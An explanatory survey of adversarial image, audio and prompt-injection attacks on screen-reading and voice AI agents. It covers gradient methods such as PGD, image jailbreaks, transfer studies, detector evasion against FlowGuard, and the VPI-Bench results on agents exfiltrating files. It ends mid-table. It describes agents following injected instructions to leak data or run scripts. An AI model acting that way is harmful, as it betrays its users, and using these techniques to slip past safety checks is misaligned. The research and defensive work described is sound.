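# Adversarial image and audio attacks on AI agents that read screens or take spoken instructions

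## How agents read screens and hear speech, and how an attacker reaches them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out step by step until it finishes a task. The first such agents received text from their tools and sent text commands back. A screen agent looks at screenshots and acts through clicks, keystrokes or commands. Research papers also call it a computer-use agent, an OS agent or a GUI agent. A voice agent takes speech or recordings as input and can call tools, for example to book an appointment. Adversarial image and audio attacks are attempts to steer these agents through what they see and hear. Placing an image on a web page that the agent will visit, or a sound in a recording that it will process, may be enough, so the attacker does not have to break into anyone's computer.

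Screen agents are recent. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not give coordinates on a screenshot, so they could not reliably tell a program where to click. Two years later, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer developers screen control as a documented feature.

### One step of a screen agent

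The core of a screen agent is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. An ordinary program connects the model to the computer, passing it screenshots and turning its replies into mouse and keyboard events. Developers call this repeated exchange the agent loop.

In an example from *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a user asks an agent to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The program running the agent first captures the screen as a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Many screens are larger than the model accepts, so the program shrinks the image. Anthropic's sample code caps the longer side at 1,568 pixels and the total at 1.15 million, which turns a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels into an image of 1330 by 864. The model might then reply with a left click at (512, 742). Those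 coordinates refer to the smaller image, so the program scales them up and clicks at about (582, 843) on the real display. It then sends the model a new screenshot, and the loop continues until the model stops requesting actions. Google's *Computer use* describes the same loop, except that the model gives positions on a grid of 1000 by 1000, whatever the size of the screen.

Many agents add a labelling stage before the model sees anything. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes this design formally. A screen parser, which is a separate piece of software, finds the buttons, texts and pictures in the screenshot, draws a numbered box around each, and lists their types, descriptions and positions. In the paper's experiments, the parser found 18 elements on a desktop and 62 on a social media page. The model can then refer to an element by its number, such as 21,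 and the program supplies the coordinates. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some web agents build the list from the page's underlying code.

Han and colleagues also describe what happens after the model answers. The reply usually mixes an explanation with a command. The agent's program extracts the command, looks up which element currently has the number given in it, and acts on that element. If the page loads in a different order next time, the same number may belong to a different element. An attack can therefore make the model write the wrong words without making the computer do the wrong thing, and a measured success rate means little unless we know which of these outcomes the experimenters counted.

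Some current agents can take several actions per reply. OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends having the GPT-6 Astra model write a short script, which can contain loops and conditions, instead of making single clicks. Anthropic's tool lets the model return several actions in one batch. This saves time, but a batch can complete a multistep operation in one turn, so Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action in the batch.

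An attacker can exploit the form of the model's input. The program joins the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, notes on earlier steps, the parser's list and the screenshot into one long sequence. In Aichberger and colleagues' desktop tests, the text alone came to about 4,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Only a small part came from the user. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) identifies two facts that are dangerous only in combination: every token in the sequence can influence the next action, and agents by default have access to all their tools at all times.

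### One step of a voice agent

When a user tells a voice agent to move a dental appointment to Friday, the input its model receives depends on the agent's architecture. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes several architectures.

In a chained pipeline, a speech recogniser first turns the sound into text. A text agent then uses the transcript to call a calendar tool with a date, for example, and a speech synthesiser reads out the confirmation. The developer can store the transcript or run policy checks on it before the agent responds. In a speech-to-speech design, a single audio-language model takes in audio directly, along with text, and outputs text or speech. It also keeps track of the conversation and calls tools itself. In OpenAI's GPT-Live, one model listens and speaks at once and hands reasoning and tool use to a separate backend.

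*Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), compares converting speech to text with feeding audio directly to the model. Converting speech to text discards tone, rhythm and overlap between speakers. Direct audio input can keep those cues, but it makes internal decisions harder to inspect.

For security this cuts both ways. An attack on a chained pipeline has to come through the recogniser as words, and those words then sit in a transcript where a filter can find them. The same transcript may give no hint that a second person was talking. A model with direct audio input could in principle hear the difference between two voices, but it also takes in properties of the sound that no transcript would record, and an attacker can adjust those too. (Some of these models first convert sound into discrete tokens, which complicates the gradient calculations below.)

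Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation of speech becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. A streaming agent can cross this boundary while the user is still talking. Anything the microphone picks up before the agent crosses it, no matter who it comes from, can shape the request.

### How small changes to an input add up

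An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or sound, computed to alter a model's output. The simplest model shows why such changes work.

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 1,000 input values by a weight and adding the results. Each weight has size 0.01, and some are positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights shifts every input by 0.03, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each shift raises the score by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, so together they raise it by 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01.

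*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this argument in general form. With $n$ inputs, weights of average size $m$ and shifts of size $\epsilon$, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$. The largest change to any one input stays at $\epsilon$, while the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, which is about 3.4 million for the shrunken screenshot in the example above.

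Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work. They shifted a photograph's pixel values by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and an image classifier changed its answer. On handwritten digits, with a much larger shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images.

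To attack a model that writes text, the attacker first fixes a target output $y$, such as a particular command. A loss function measures how far the model is from producing it. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th token of the target, given the input and the target's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9 to the loss, and one with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01. When the loss is close to zero, the model will almost certainly write the target.

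During training, developers compute how the loss changes with each weight and adjust the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$, which measures how the loss changes with each input value. The attacker uses the gradient's sign at each pixel to decide whether to make that pixel slightly brighter or darker.

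A perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, for example 16 steps out of 255, or about 6 percent of the range. The shift of 0.03 in the worked example, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 8 steps. Researchers use the budget as a rough stand-in for "a person would not notice", but a change that disappears in a photograph of foliage may show up on a plain grey background. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) called for better measures of perceptual similarity.

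Projected gradient descent, or PGD, puts these parts together. For an attack toward a chosen target, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} - \alpha \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker starts from the current version of the input $x^t$ and moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes the budget allows, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel began at 100 and the budget is 16, the projection changes a value of 118 to 116. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the process. Mądry and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus sign because their attacker wanted to raise the loss on the correct label. For sound, the attacker changes the samples of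 the recording instead of pixels.

To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of small test images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do significantly better. That conjecture is based on tiny images and classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) nevertheless describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack, and attacks on agents still build on it.

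The formula contains $\theta$, the model's weights, so an attacker needs them to use it. A white-box attacker has the weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs. An attacker without the target's weights can make the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Christian Szegedy and other researchers had already found that one altered image often fools several classifiers with different designs or training data, a result that Goodfellow and colleagues set out to explain. But transfer attacks tend to be weaker than white-box attacks. One network that Mądry and colleagues hardened kept 46 percent accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks and 64 percent against black-box and transfer attacks.

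White-box access is plausible when an agent is built on an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model. Han and colleagues divide such an attack into two phases. In the first, the attacker prepares an image at leisure with full access to a copy of the agent. In the second, the image is on a web page, and the attacker cannot inspect the running agent, change the user's request or choose what else the page displays. If the agent's weights are secret, the attacker cannot prepare an image this way, and the threat depends largely on whether images prepared on other models transfer to the agent.

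### Hidden changes, open instructions and false appearances

Attackers can reach an agent in several ways. Subtle perturbations take the most skill to make and are the hardest for people to notice. The altered image may contain no words, so a filter that searches for suspicious text will find nothing.

An attacker can also write the instruction out or speak it, which takes much less work. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a real attack of this kind on OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent. A user asks the agent to look into a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub. The project is public, so anyone can post a report. This one contains instructions for the agent to find the user's private email address on another site where the user is logged in and send it to a domain the attacker owns. The attack required no gradients or knowledge of the model's weights. Anthropic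 warns that instructions on web pages or in images may override the user's, and runs classifiers over screenshots to flag them. Google offers a similar scan as an option. Attackers can try to evade both detectors.

An attacker can mislead an agent with a false appearance instead of an instruction. For example, the attacker can draw a button that looks like "Next" but leads to a purchase, or a pop-up that looks like a message from the operating system. The agent still pursues the user's goal but is wrong about what is on the screen. Teaching the agent to ignore instructions from strangers does not help much, because this attack doesn't use any. The nearest equivalent in audio is a voice that the agent mistakes for its user's.

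Attackers can also combine these methods. A pop-up may imitate a system dialogue and contain an instruction. A perturbation may create a false appearance that affects only the model. For example, a perturbed product photo may look ordinary to a shopper while the agent takes it for the best match to the request.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two kinds of attacker can use the same altered image. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who wants the model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. The user controls the whole conversation, including any attached images and recordings, and can try as often as the service permits. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls some of the content the agent takes in and wants the agent to follow the attacker instead of the user, who is normally the victim. Meng and colleagues, for example,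 assume an attacker who can write an Amazon product review or the title of a GitHub report but doesn't control either site.

An injected action need not be one that a model would refuse. Sending an email, for example, is ordinary and becomes harmful only because the wrong person asked for it. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore offers limited protection against injection, and a jailbreak result does not by itself show that an attacker can take over an agent.

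Agents cannot ignore everything they find. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise a report, discovers that it depends on another one, and summarises both. The agent changed its task because of something it read, as the user would want. The paper distinguishes this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. The source of an instruction is hard to establish on a screen, where all content arrives as pixels in one picture.

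### Least privilege, and why it is hard to apply to a click

Models cannot reliably tell good instructions from bad, so security engineers prefer to limit what a deceived agent can do. They apply the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. For agents, this means giving each component only the permissions its task needs.

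An email tool shows how this works with text. Suppose the agent can call send_email(to, body), and the user has asked it to answer two colleagues. A program separate from the model checks the "to" field and blocks any message to an address other than theirs. Even if an injected instruction tricks the model into trying to send the user's files to a stranger, the program blocks the message.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built a version of this called Conseca. A language model that is given only trusted information writes a policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send mail only from the user's own account, only to addresses at the company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It did not let the agent delete anything. The researchers then planted an email with instructions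 to forward all messages about security flaws. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The agent completed 12 of 20 tasks on average with Conseca, against 14 without any policy. The policy would also still allow a false message to an approved colleague if it had the right subject line.

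All of this depends on a call whose meaning is plain from its name and arguments. A reader can tell what send_email(to, body) will do once the arguments are filled in, but not what click(x, y) will do. Meng and colleagues point out that the same click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is at that position, and that a rule permitting clicks at one coordinate and forbidding them at another fails as soon as the page scrolls. Forbidding a command outright does not work well either. When they blocked a browser agent from navigating directly to a site, the agent searched for the site and clicked the result.

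Google's tool attaches a short statement of intent to each click. The statement is useful for debugging, but it is a poor basis for a security check because the model writes it after looking at the same untrusted screen.

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, checks the requests that the browser sends to a website and blocks those that the task's policy does not permit. Any click that changes something on the server ends in such a request, and the request has a definite meaning, such as "add a login key to this account". The system relies on website developers or other trusted parties to describe what each request does, and it covers only actions inside web pages. It also does not track why the agent made a request, so an injected action goes through if the policy allows it.

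Voice agents mostly avoid the problem with clicks because they tend to call named tools, and a checker can inspect those calls as it would a text agent's. Identifying who spoke the request is harder.

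## Image jailbreaks, and whether attack images work on models they were not made for

In 2023 researchers began using gradient attacks to make vision-language models output chosen text instead of a wrong label. Qi and colleagues computed an image that made a model more likely to write sentences from a small derogatory collection. The same image also made the model comply with harmful requests that went well beyond that collection. Carlini and colleagues used attack images to make three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, produce toxic text.

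In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey and colleagues made images that jailbroke models, but also images that forced a model to output a fixed string, produce disinformation or leak the user's input. In one leak test, they altered five random photographs so that each would make the model repeat whatever the user had typed, surrounded by four random dictionary words. The images succeeded 90 percent of the time on average. Such a leak harms the user, so this attack is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak.

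All of these attackers had the weights of the model they attacked. Their success rates should be compared with a baseline, because the models of the time were not very safe even without an attack. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) reports results for Qi's method on MiniGPT-4, with each pixel value changed by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. On requests about violence and crime, the model gave harmful answers 80 percent of the time with the altered image and 50.1 percent of the time with an ordinary one.

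### Requests hidden in pictures

Some image jailbreaks need no gradients. In FigStep (Gong et al., 2023), the attacker writes the forbidden request in an image as an unfinished list, and the typed message only asks the model to complete the list. The model can read words in images, but its safety training dealt mostly with typed requests.

In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) measured how often prompts led to a harmful response from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Typed harmful requests succeeded 38.2 percent of the time, and FigStep, which puts the request in a picture as text, succeeded 84 percent. An attacker can try the same picture on any model that reads text in images, but every new request needs a new picture.

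Other attackers split a harmful request between text and an image that each look harmless, so the harmful meaning appears only when the model combines them. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani and colleagues, 2023) paired a vague typed question with an image that the model's vision encoder, which turns pixels into features, represented as a forbidden subject. This attack succeeded 87 percent of the time in Yeon and colleagues' tests.

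Newer models can still be more vulnerable to harmful requests in images than in text. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models with four ways of conveying a harmful request through pictures, including symbols, substituted objects and visual puzzles. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a cipher made of images succeeded 40.9 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 percent for an equivalent text cipher. They conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful intent conveyed through images.

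### The 2024 search for an image that transfers

Readable text moves easily from model to model. Whether optimised pixels do so matters more for closed models, whose weights an attacker cannot get.

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can estimate the gradient by running the model on altered images. Guan and colleagues add a small random pattern to one copy of the image, subtract it from another, and compare the model's loss on the two. The difference shows roughly which direction lowers the loss. With 50,000 runs of the model per attack and no limit on the pixel changes, they jailbroke three older open models on 60 to 83 percent of 100 test requests, as judged by humans. However, the method needs the probability that the model gives to particular harmful sentences, which a service that returns only text does not reveal.

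The other way is transfer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of it for jailbreaks, reported in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Most came from the Prismatic family, which combines several vision encoders with several language models under different training recipes. The researchers added 18 models of their own, built on Llama 2 and 3, Gemma, Mistral and Phi 3. This let them change one factor at a time.

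Their attacker wants one image that makes a model answer any harmful request. The objective is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, summed over many pairs of a harmful request and a harmful answer, and over every model under attack:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{m} \log p_m\left(\text{answer}_n \mid \text{request}_n, x\right)$$

The attacker could set every pixel of a 512 by 512 image to any value. Claude 3 Opus then scored the answers from 1 to 5, giving high scores only to those that were both harmful and of real use to someone with bad intentions. The percentages below are rescaled averages of these scores, not shares of successful attacks.

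The image always jailbroke the model it was made on in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not that model's language model had gone through safety training. It did not jailbreak other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with the original. The researchers then made single images against groups of eight models at once. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it.

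The next experiments tested conditions under which transfer should be easy. Four models started from identical parts and differed only in whether they had received extra training data. An image made on one raised the scores of the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the model it was made for. Another experiment used an image made on a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on later versions of the same model. After three passes the score was about 40 percent, barely above the 30 percent that the model got with no attack. Images made on eight models closely related to the target reached nearly the full score, but an attacker is unlikely to have eight models that closely related to a closed commercial one.

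Niu and colleagues earlier reported jailbreak images that transferred between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this result, mainly because of the scoring. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, even nonsense, and did not report success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent a prompt from Niu's published example to the same target with no image, they got almost the same harmful answer.

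### Why the jailbreak images stayed put

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first concerns the connector, a small network that converts the vision encoder's output into a form the language model can take in. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, and others train both together from the start. Images made on a model trained jointly from the start did not transfer at all to an otherwise identical model whose connector was first trained alone. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on how a picture enters the language model.

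The second explanation is a conjecture that attacks fail to transfer because an image gives the optimiser so many options. A well-known text jailbreak chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of up to 160,000, so the number of possibilities has about 100 digits. For the image, that number has about 1.9 million digits. With so many options, the optimiser can find an image that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight at once, without finding anything that models have in common.

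Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed the idea about the connector into a theory. Imagine a network that turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and computes a score $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network computes exactly the same score from a rotated version of those numbers. An attacker who changes $x$ harms both networks equally, since they agree on every input. Suppose instead that the attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the internal numbers. The first score moves by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, where $Q$ is the rotation. For a random rotation and the attack that is best against the first network, the second effect is on average this fraction of the first in size:

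$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 internal numbers, that is about 1.2 percent, and half the time it points the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image is this second kind of attack. The language model learned from text, and it receives a picture as internal numbers whose layout is specific to each model. If so, text attacks should transfer better, and they did. The researchers made text suffixes against two Prismatic models at a time and tried them on 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100 percent. Images also transferred, but only between models whose connectors produce numbers with a similar layout.

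The theory's labels are open to dispute. A picture is ordinary input to a vision-language model, and the theory does not imply that every change to its pixels must fail on other models. If two models' encoders represent some property of pictures similarly, an attack on that property could transfer, which is roughly how the 2026 attacks work.

### Closed models that describe the wrong picture

In the 2026 attacks the goal is to make a model describe a different picture. The attacker has a source image, such as a photograph of a parrot, and a target image, such as a market scene. The attacker alters the source slightly, and a commercial model that looks at it should describe the market. This is a transfer attack, computed on freely available vision encoders. In its basic form the objective is

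$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\left(f_m(x_s+\delta),\, f_m(x_t)\right)$$

Here $x_s$ and $x_t$ are the source and target images, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\epsilon$ is the budget, and $f_m$ is one of $M$ encoders. The cosine is 1 when an encoder's features for two images point in the same direction. The formula includes neither a refusal nor a target sentence for the model to write.

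*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents a version called VISTA. It covers parts of the source image to find which ones most affect a model's description, then concentrates the perturbation there. One variant runs this test on an open model and never queries the target model. The other sends the target model 121 queries per image. For scoring, the target model describes both the altered image and the target image, and a language model rates how similar the descriptions are on a scale from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.3 or more counts as success.

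Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, use three encoders and no queries, and require a higher rating for success, above 0.5. They compared internal features across models and found that open encoders and the vision parts of two open vision-language models organise images similarly across several late layers, so their attack, O-Attack, targets several of those layers instead of only the last. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested newer models and also used a language model as judge. All three studies allow changes of up to 16 steps out of 255.

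| Study | Trials per model | Success rates at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, no queries | 100 | GPT-5 93%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 81%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 121 queries | 100 | GPT-5 97%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 85%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70% |
| Nie and colleagues, no queries | 1,000 | GPT-5.4 77.2%, Gemini 3.1 80.9%, Claude 4.6 81.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, no queries | 100 | GPT-6 Astra 60%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 97% |

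This table is a poor basis for ranking the attacks, because the choice of encoders, images and model version can evidently change a rate by tens of points. An older method called FOA-Attack scored 20 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, but 50.2 percent on Claude 4.6 in Nie and colleagues' tests, even though the latter used the stricter threshold. No company's model has consistently been the hardest target either. Claude resisted best in the first study and worst in the third.

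A successful attack may also match its target only loosely. The researchers gave each target image three keywords. When VISTA made no queries, GPT-5's description matched at least one keyword in 88 percent of trials, but all three in only 19 percent. So the attacker can usually get the model to describe roughly the right thing, but controls the details much less often.

Attacks also succeed less often when the budget is smaller. On six commercial models, Nie and colleagues' average success rate fell from 81.4 percent at 16 steps to 67.3 percent at 12 and 47.7 percent at 8. At 4 steps, every attack Zhao and colleagues tried was weak on the two GPT-6 models.

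More reasoning does not seem to protect models from these attacks. O-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 70 percent of the time with high reasoning effort and 64 percent with none. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes mentioned strange artefacts in the image but still described the false scene.

### Is a false description easier to transfer than a jailbreak?

Results so far suggest that attacks that change what a model says it sees transfer fairly well to other models, while attacks that break a refusal transfer poorly. Attacks that force an exact string may be the hardest to transfer. Bailey and colleagues used two models at once to try to make non-jailbreak images that transferred, but failed. Aichberger and colleagues' image patches, which make a desktop agent write an exact command, also failed on a model not used to make them.

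Similarities between vision encoders may explain the ordering. Developers train these encoders on similar collections of captioned pictures, so different encoders represent a market in similar ways. Once an attacker has pushed an image's features toward "market", the target's own connector and language model turn them into a fluent description. A jailbreak image has to change whether the language model refuses, and an image meant to produce an exact string has to control every token, so both depend on parts that differ more between models. The keyword results fit this explanation, since success drops steeply as the required output becomes more specific.

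The jailbreak studies and the description studies are hard to compare because they used different models, optimisers and judges, and none of them pursued all three goals under the same conditions. Some of the gap may come from better optimisation. Schaeffer and colleagues said that their findings might have been very different if they had optimised the images another way.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for that possibility in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their attacker uses a single open model to make one image, intended to break refusals on models the attacker cannot inspect. They restricted the image so that the optimiser could not rely on fragile pixel patterns, which is in line with Schaeffer and colleagues' conjecture about freedom. They also replaced the exact target answer with a looser goal that rewards output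 close to the target in meaning. They tested the image on open models from several families and on three small commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They report a substantially higher average success rate on unseen models than earlier gradient methods.

So images that overcome a model's refusals can work on models they were not made for. But Cui and colleagues achieved this by making the goal less exact and the image more meaningful, which supports the distinction more than it weakens it. Their restrictions favour recognisable shapes and letters over invisible noise. Similarly, in *Image Hijacks*, when a patch had to work anywhere in the picture, readable words from the intended output appeared in it.

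In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for an image that makes a model answer harmful requests. VISTA and O-Attack do not attempt that, so the results against GPT-5 and its successors do not overturn the 2024 finding. They do contradict the paper's broader suggestion that vision-language models may resist gradient-based transfer in general. Cui and colleagues challenge the narrower finding directly, but the commercial models they targeted were small.

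A false description can still defeat a safety measure. Nie and colleagues asked models whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. GPT-5.5 identified 76.3 percent of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1 percent after it. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 65.7 percent to 1 percent. Because the models described the unsafe images as harmless, the attacker did not have to overcome a refusal.

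This kind of attack also suits a third party, who cannot choose what the user will ask. When Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models ordinary questions about altered images, average accuracy fell from 60.7 percent to 16.1 percent. This shows that the images can still mislead models when the question changes, although a wrong answer is not necessarily the one the attacker wanted.

### FlowGuard: comparing the picture with the text

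Yeon and colleagues presented a defence called FlowGuard in July 2026. It rests on the observation that a normal picture and a normal question about it fit together, while a jailbreak tends to create a conflict between them. FlowGuard runs the model three times: with the text alone, with the image and a neutral prompt, and with both together. Each time it records only the probabilities for the first token of the answer, $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{mm}$. From these it computes four numbers:

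$$U_v = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{mm}\,\|\,P_t), \qquad U_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{mm}\,\|\,P_v)$$

$$R = 1-\mathrm{JSD}(P_t\,\|\,P_v), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_t)+H(P_v)}{2}-H(P_{mm})$$

The first two measure how far the combined prediction differs from the prediction based on the text or the image alone. $R$ measures how well the text and image predictions agree. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so $S$ is positive when seeing both inputs makes the model more certain than seeing only one. An anomaly detector learns the usual range of the four numbers from 10,000 harmless image-question pairs. If a new input falls outside that range, FlowGuard stops the model from answering.

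On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with requests from a standard set of harmful prompts, FlowGuard cut FigStep's success rate from 84 to 7.2 percent. It cut the success rate of Qi and colleagues' gradient attack from 51 to 6.1 percent, and that of a second gradient attack from 56.2 to 6.4 percent. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier, cut FigStep's success rate further, to 4.1 percent, but did worse than FlowGuard on both gradient attacks. FlowGuard wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of harmless inputs and took about 1.3 seconds per input. It needs token probabilities, so an outsider can add it to a closed model only if the provider reveals them.

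These tests covered jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests. Yeon and colleagues' main tests did not include attacks that make the model mistake a photograph of one ordinary scene for another, which might not conflict with the user's question.

Yeon and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and had the model's gradients. This attacker lowered the jailbreak loss while disguising the attack by pulling the four numbers toward their average for harmless inputs. When the attacker put no weight on disguise, the attack produced harmful answers 94.5 percent of the time, but its anomaly score averaged 0.82, and the defence blocks anything above 0.5. With the heaviest weight on disguise, the score dropped to 0.48, but the attack worked only 6.8 percent of the time. Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot achieve both success and disguise.

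The results at the middle setting are less reassuring. The attack produced harmful answers 42.1 percent of the time, with an average score of 0.61. The researchers count this as detected, but the average does not show how many successful attacks scored below 0.5. An attack looked more anomalous than a harmless input in only about 78 percent of random pairings, so the two groups overlap. The detector is also a set of decision trees with no usable gradient, so the attacker minimised the distance to the average harmless input instead of the detector's actual score. An attacker who could query the detector and search for inputs just inside its boundary would be a harder test.

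In a second test, Yeon and colleagues optimised the text and the image separately toward the same compliant opening words, so that the two inputs would agree. The attack succeeded 86.4 percent of the time without a defence and 11.2 percent of the time with FlowGuard. The text and the image now made the same first token most likely, but the rest of the probabilities still differed, and $S$ averaged −0.31, compared with +0.42 for harmless inputs. The researchers had not optimised either the text or the image against FlowGuard's four numbers.

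## Readable instructions placed on the screen: VPI-Bench

An attacker who writes an instruction in readable text only needs a place to put it. The seriousness of the attack depends on how often screen agents follow the instruction.

Early tests, such as Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), measured whether computer agents clicked on pop-ups. A click alone may do little harm, however. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether visual prompt injection (VPI) led agents to send a private file off the user's machine or run an unauthorised command.

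### What the attacker can do, and what counts as success

Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor how the agent works. The attacker can only add content to a site by ordinary means, such as running a shop page or sending an email. The attack does not optimize a loss function. The user gives the agent a harmless task, the page shows an instruction for a second task the user never asked for, and the attacker succeeds if the agent carries out the second task. Cao and colleagues also assume that nobody watches the agent while it works, which matters because the instructions are in plain view and a person at the screen would usually notice them.

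The benchmark has 306 test cases on imitations of five platforms. The attacker's instruction appears in a pop-up on the imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, as a chat message on Messenger, and as an email in the email client. The user asks the agent to find the cheapest glasses or a hotel in New York, summarise the news, or help with messages. The attacker may want the agent to copy bank details from a file into a form, upload a document and then delete it, or download a script and run it. Just over half of the cases combine a leak of private data with an unauthorised change.

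The email and chat cases are the most realistic, since anyone who has the address can send a message. An attacker would find it harder to get such a pop-up onto Amazon or the BBC, and VPI-Bench did not test whether the real sites would allow it.

Three language models read the log of each trial and vote on whether the agent took any action toward the malicious task and whether it finished every step. With $N$ trials, the attempted rate is $N_{\text{attempted}}/N$ and the success rate is $N_{\text{successful}}/N$. On 100 logs that people had also labelled, the vote matched the human labels 98 percent of the time for attempts and 95 percent for completion.

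Neither the attempted count nor the completed count is enough alone. If the attacker asks for a file to be uploaded and then deleted, and the agent only uploads it, the trial counts as attempted but not completed, although the attacker now has the file. UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate screens, attempted 78.95 percent of the attacks on Amazon but completed none, because it could not carry out the steps. A more capable model that attempted as many would have completed some.

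### Results for models available in 2025

The benchmark covers two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents work from screenshots and control a whole machine, including its files and command line. Browser-use agents stay inside a browser, where they can also read the page's underlying code. Each cell gives the attempted rate, then the completed rate, in percent.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
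|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
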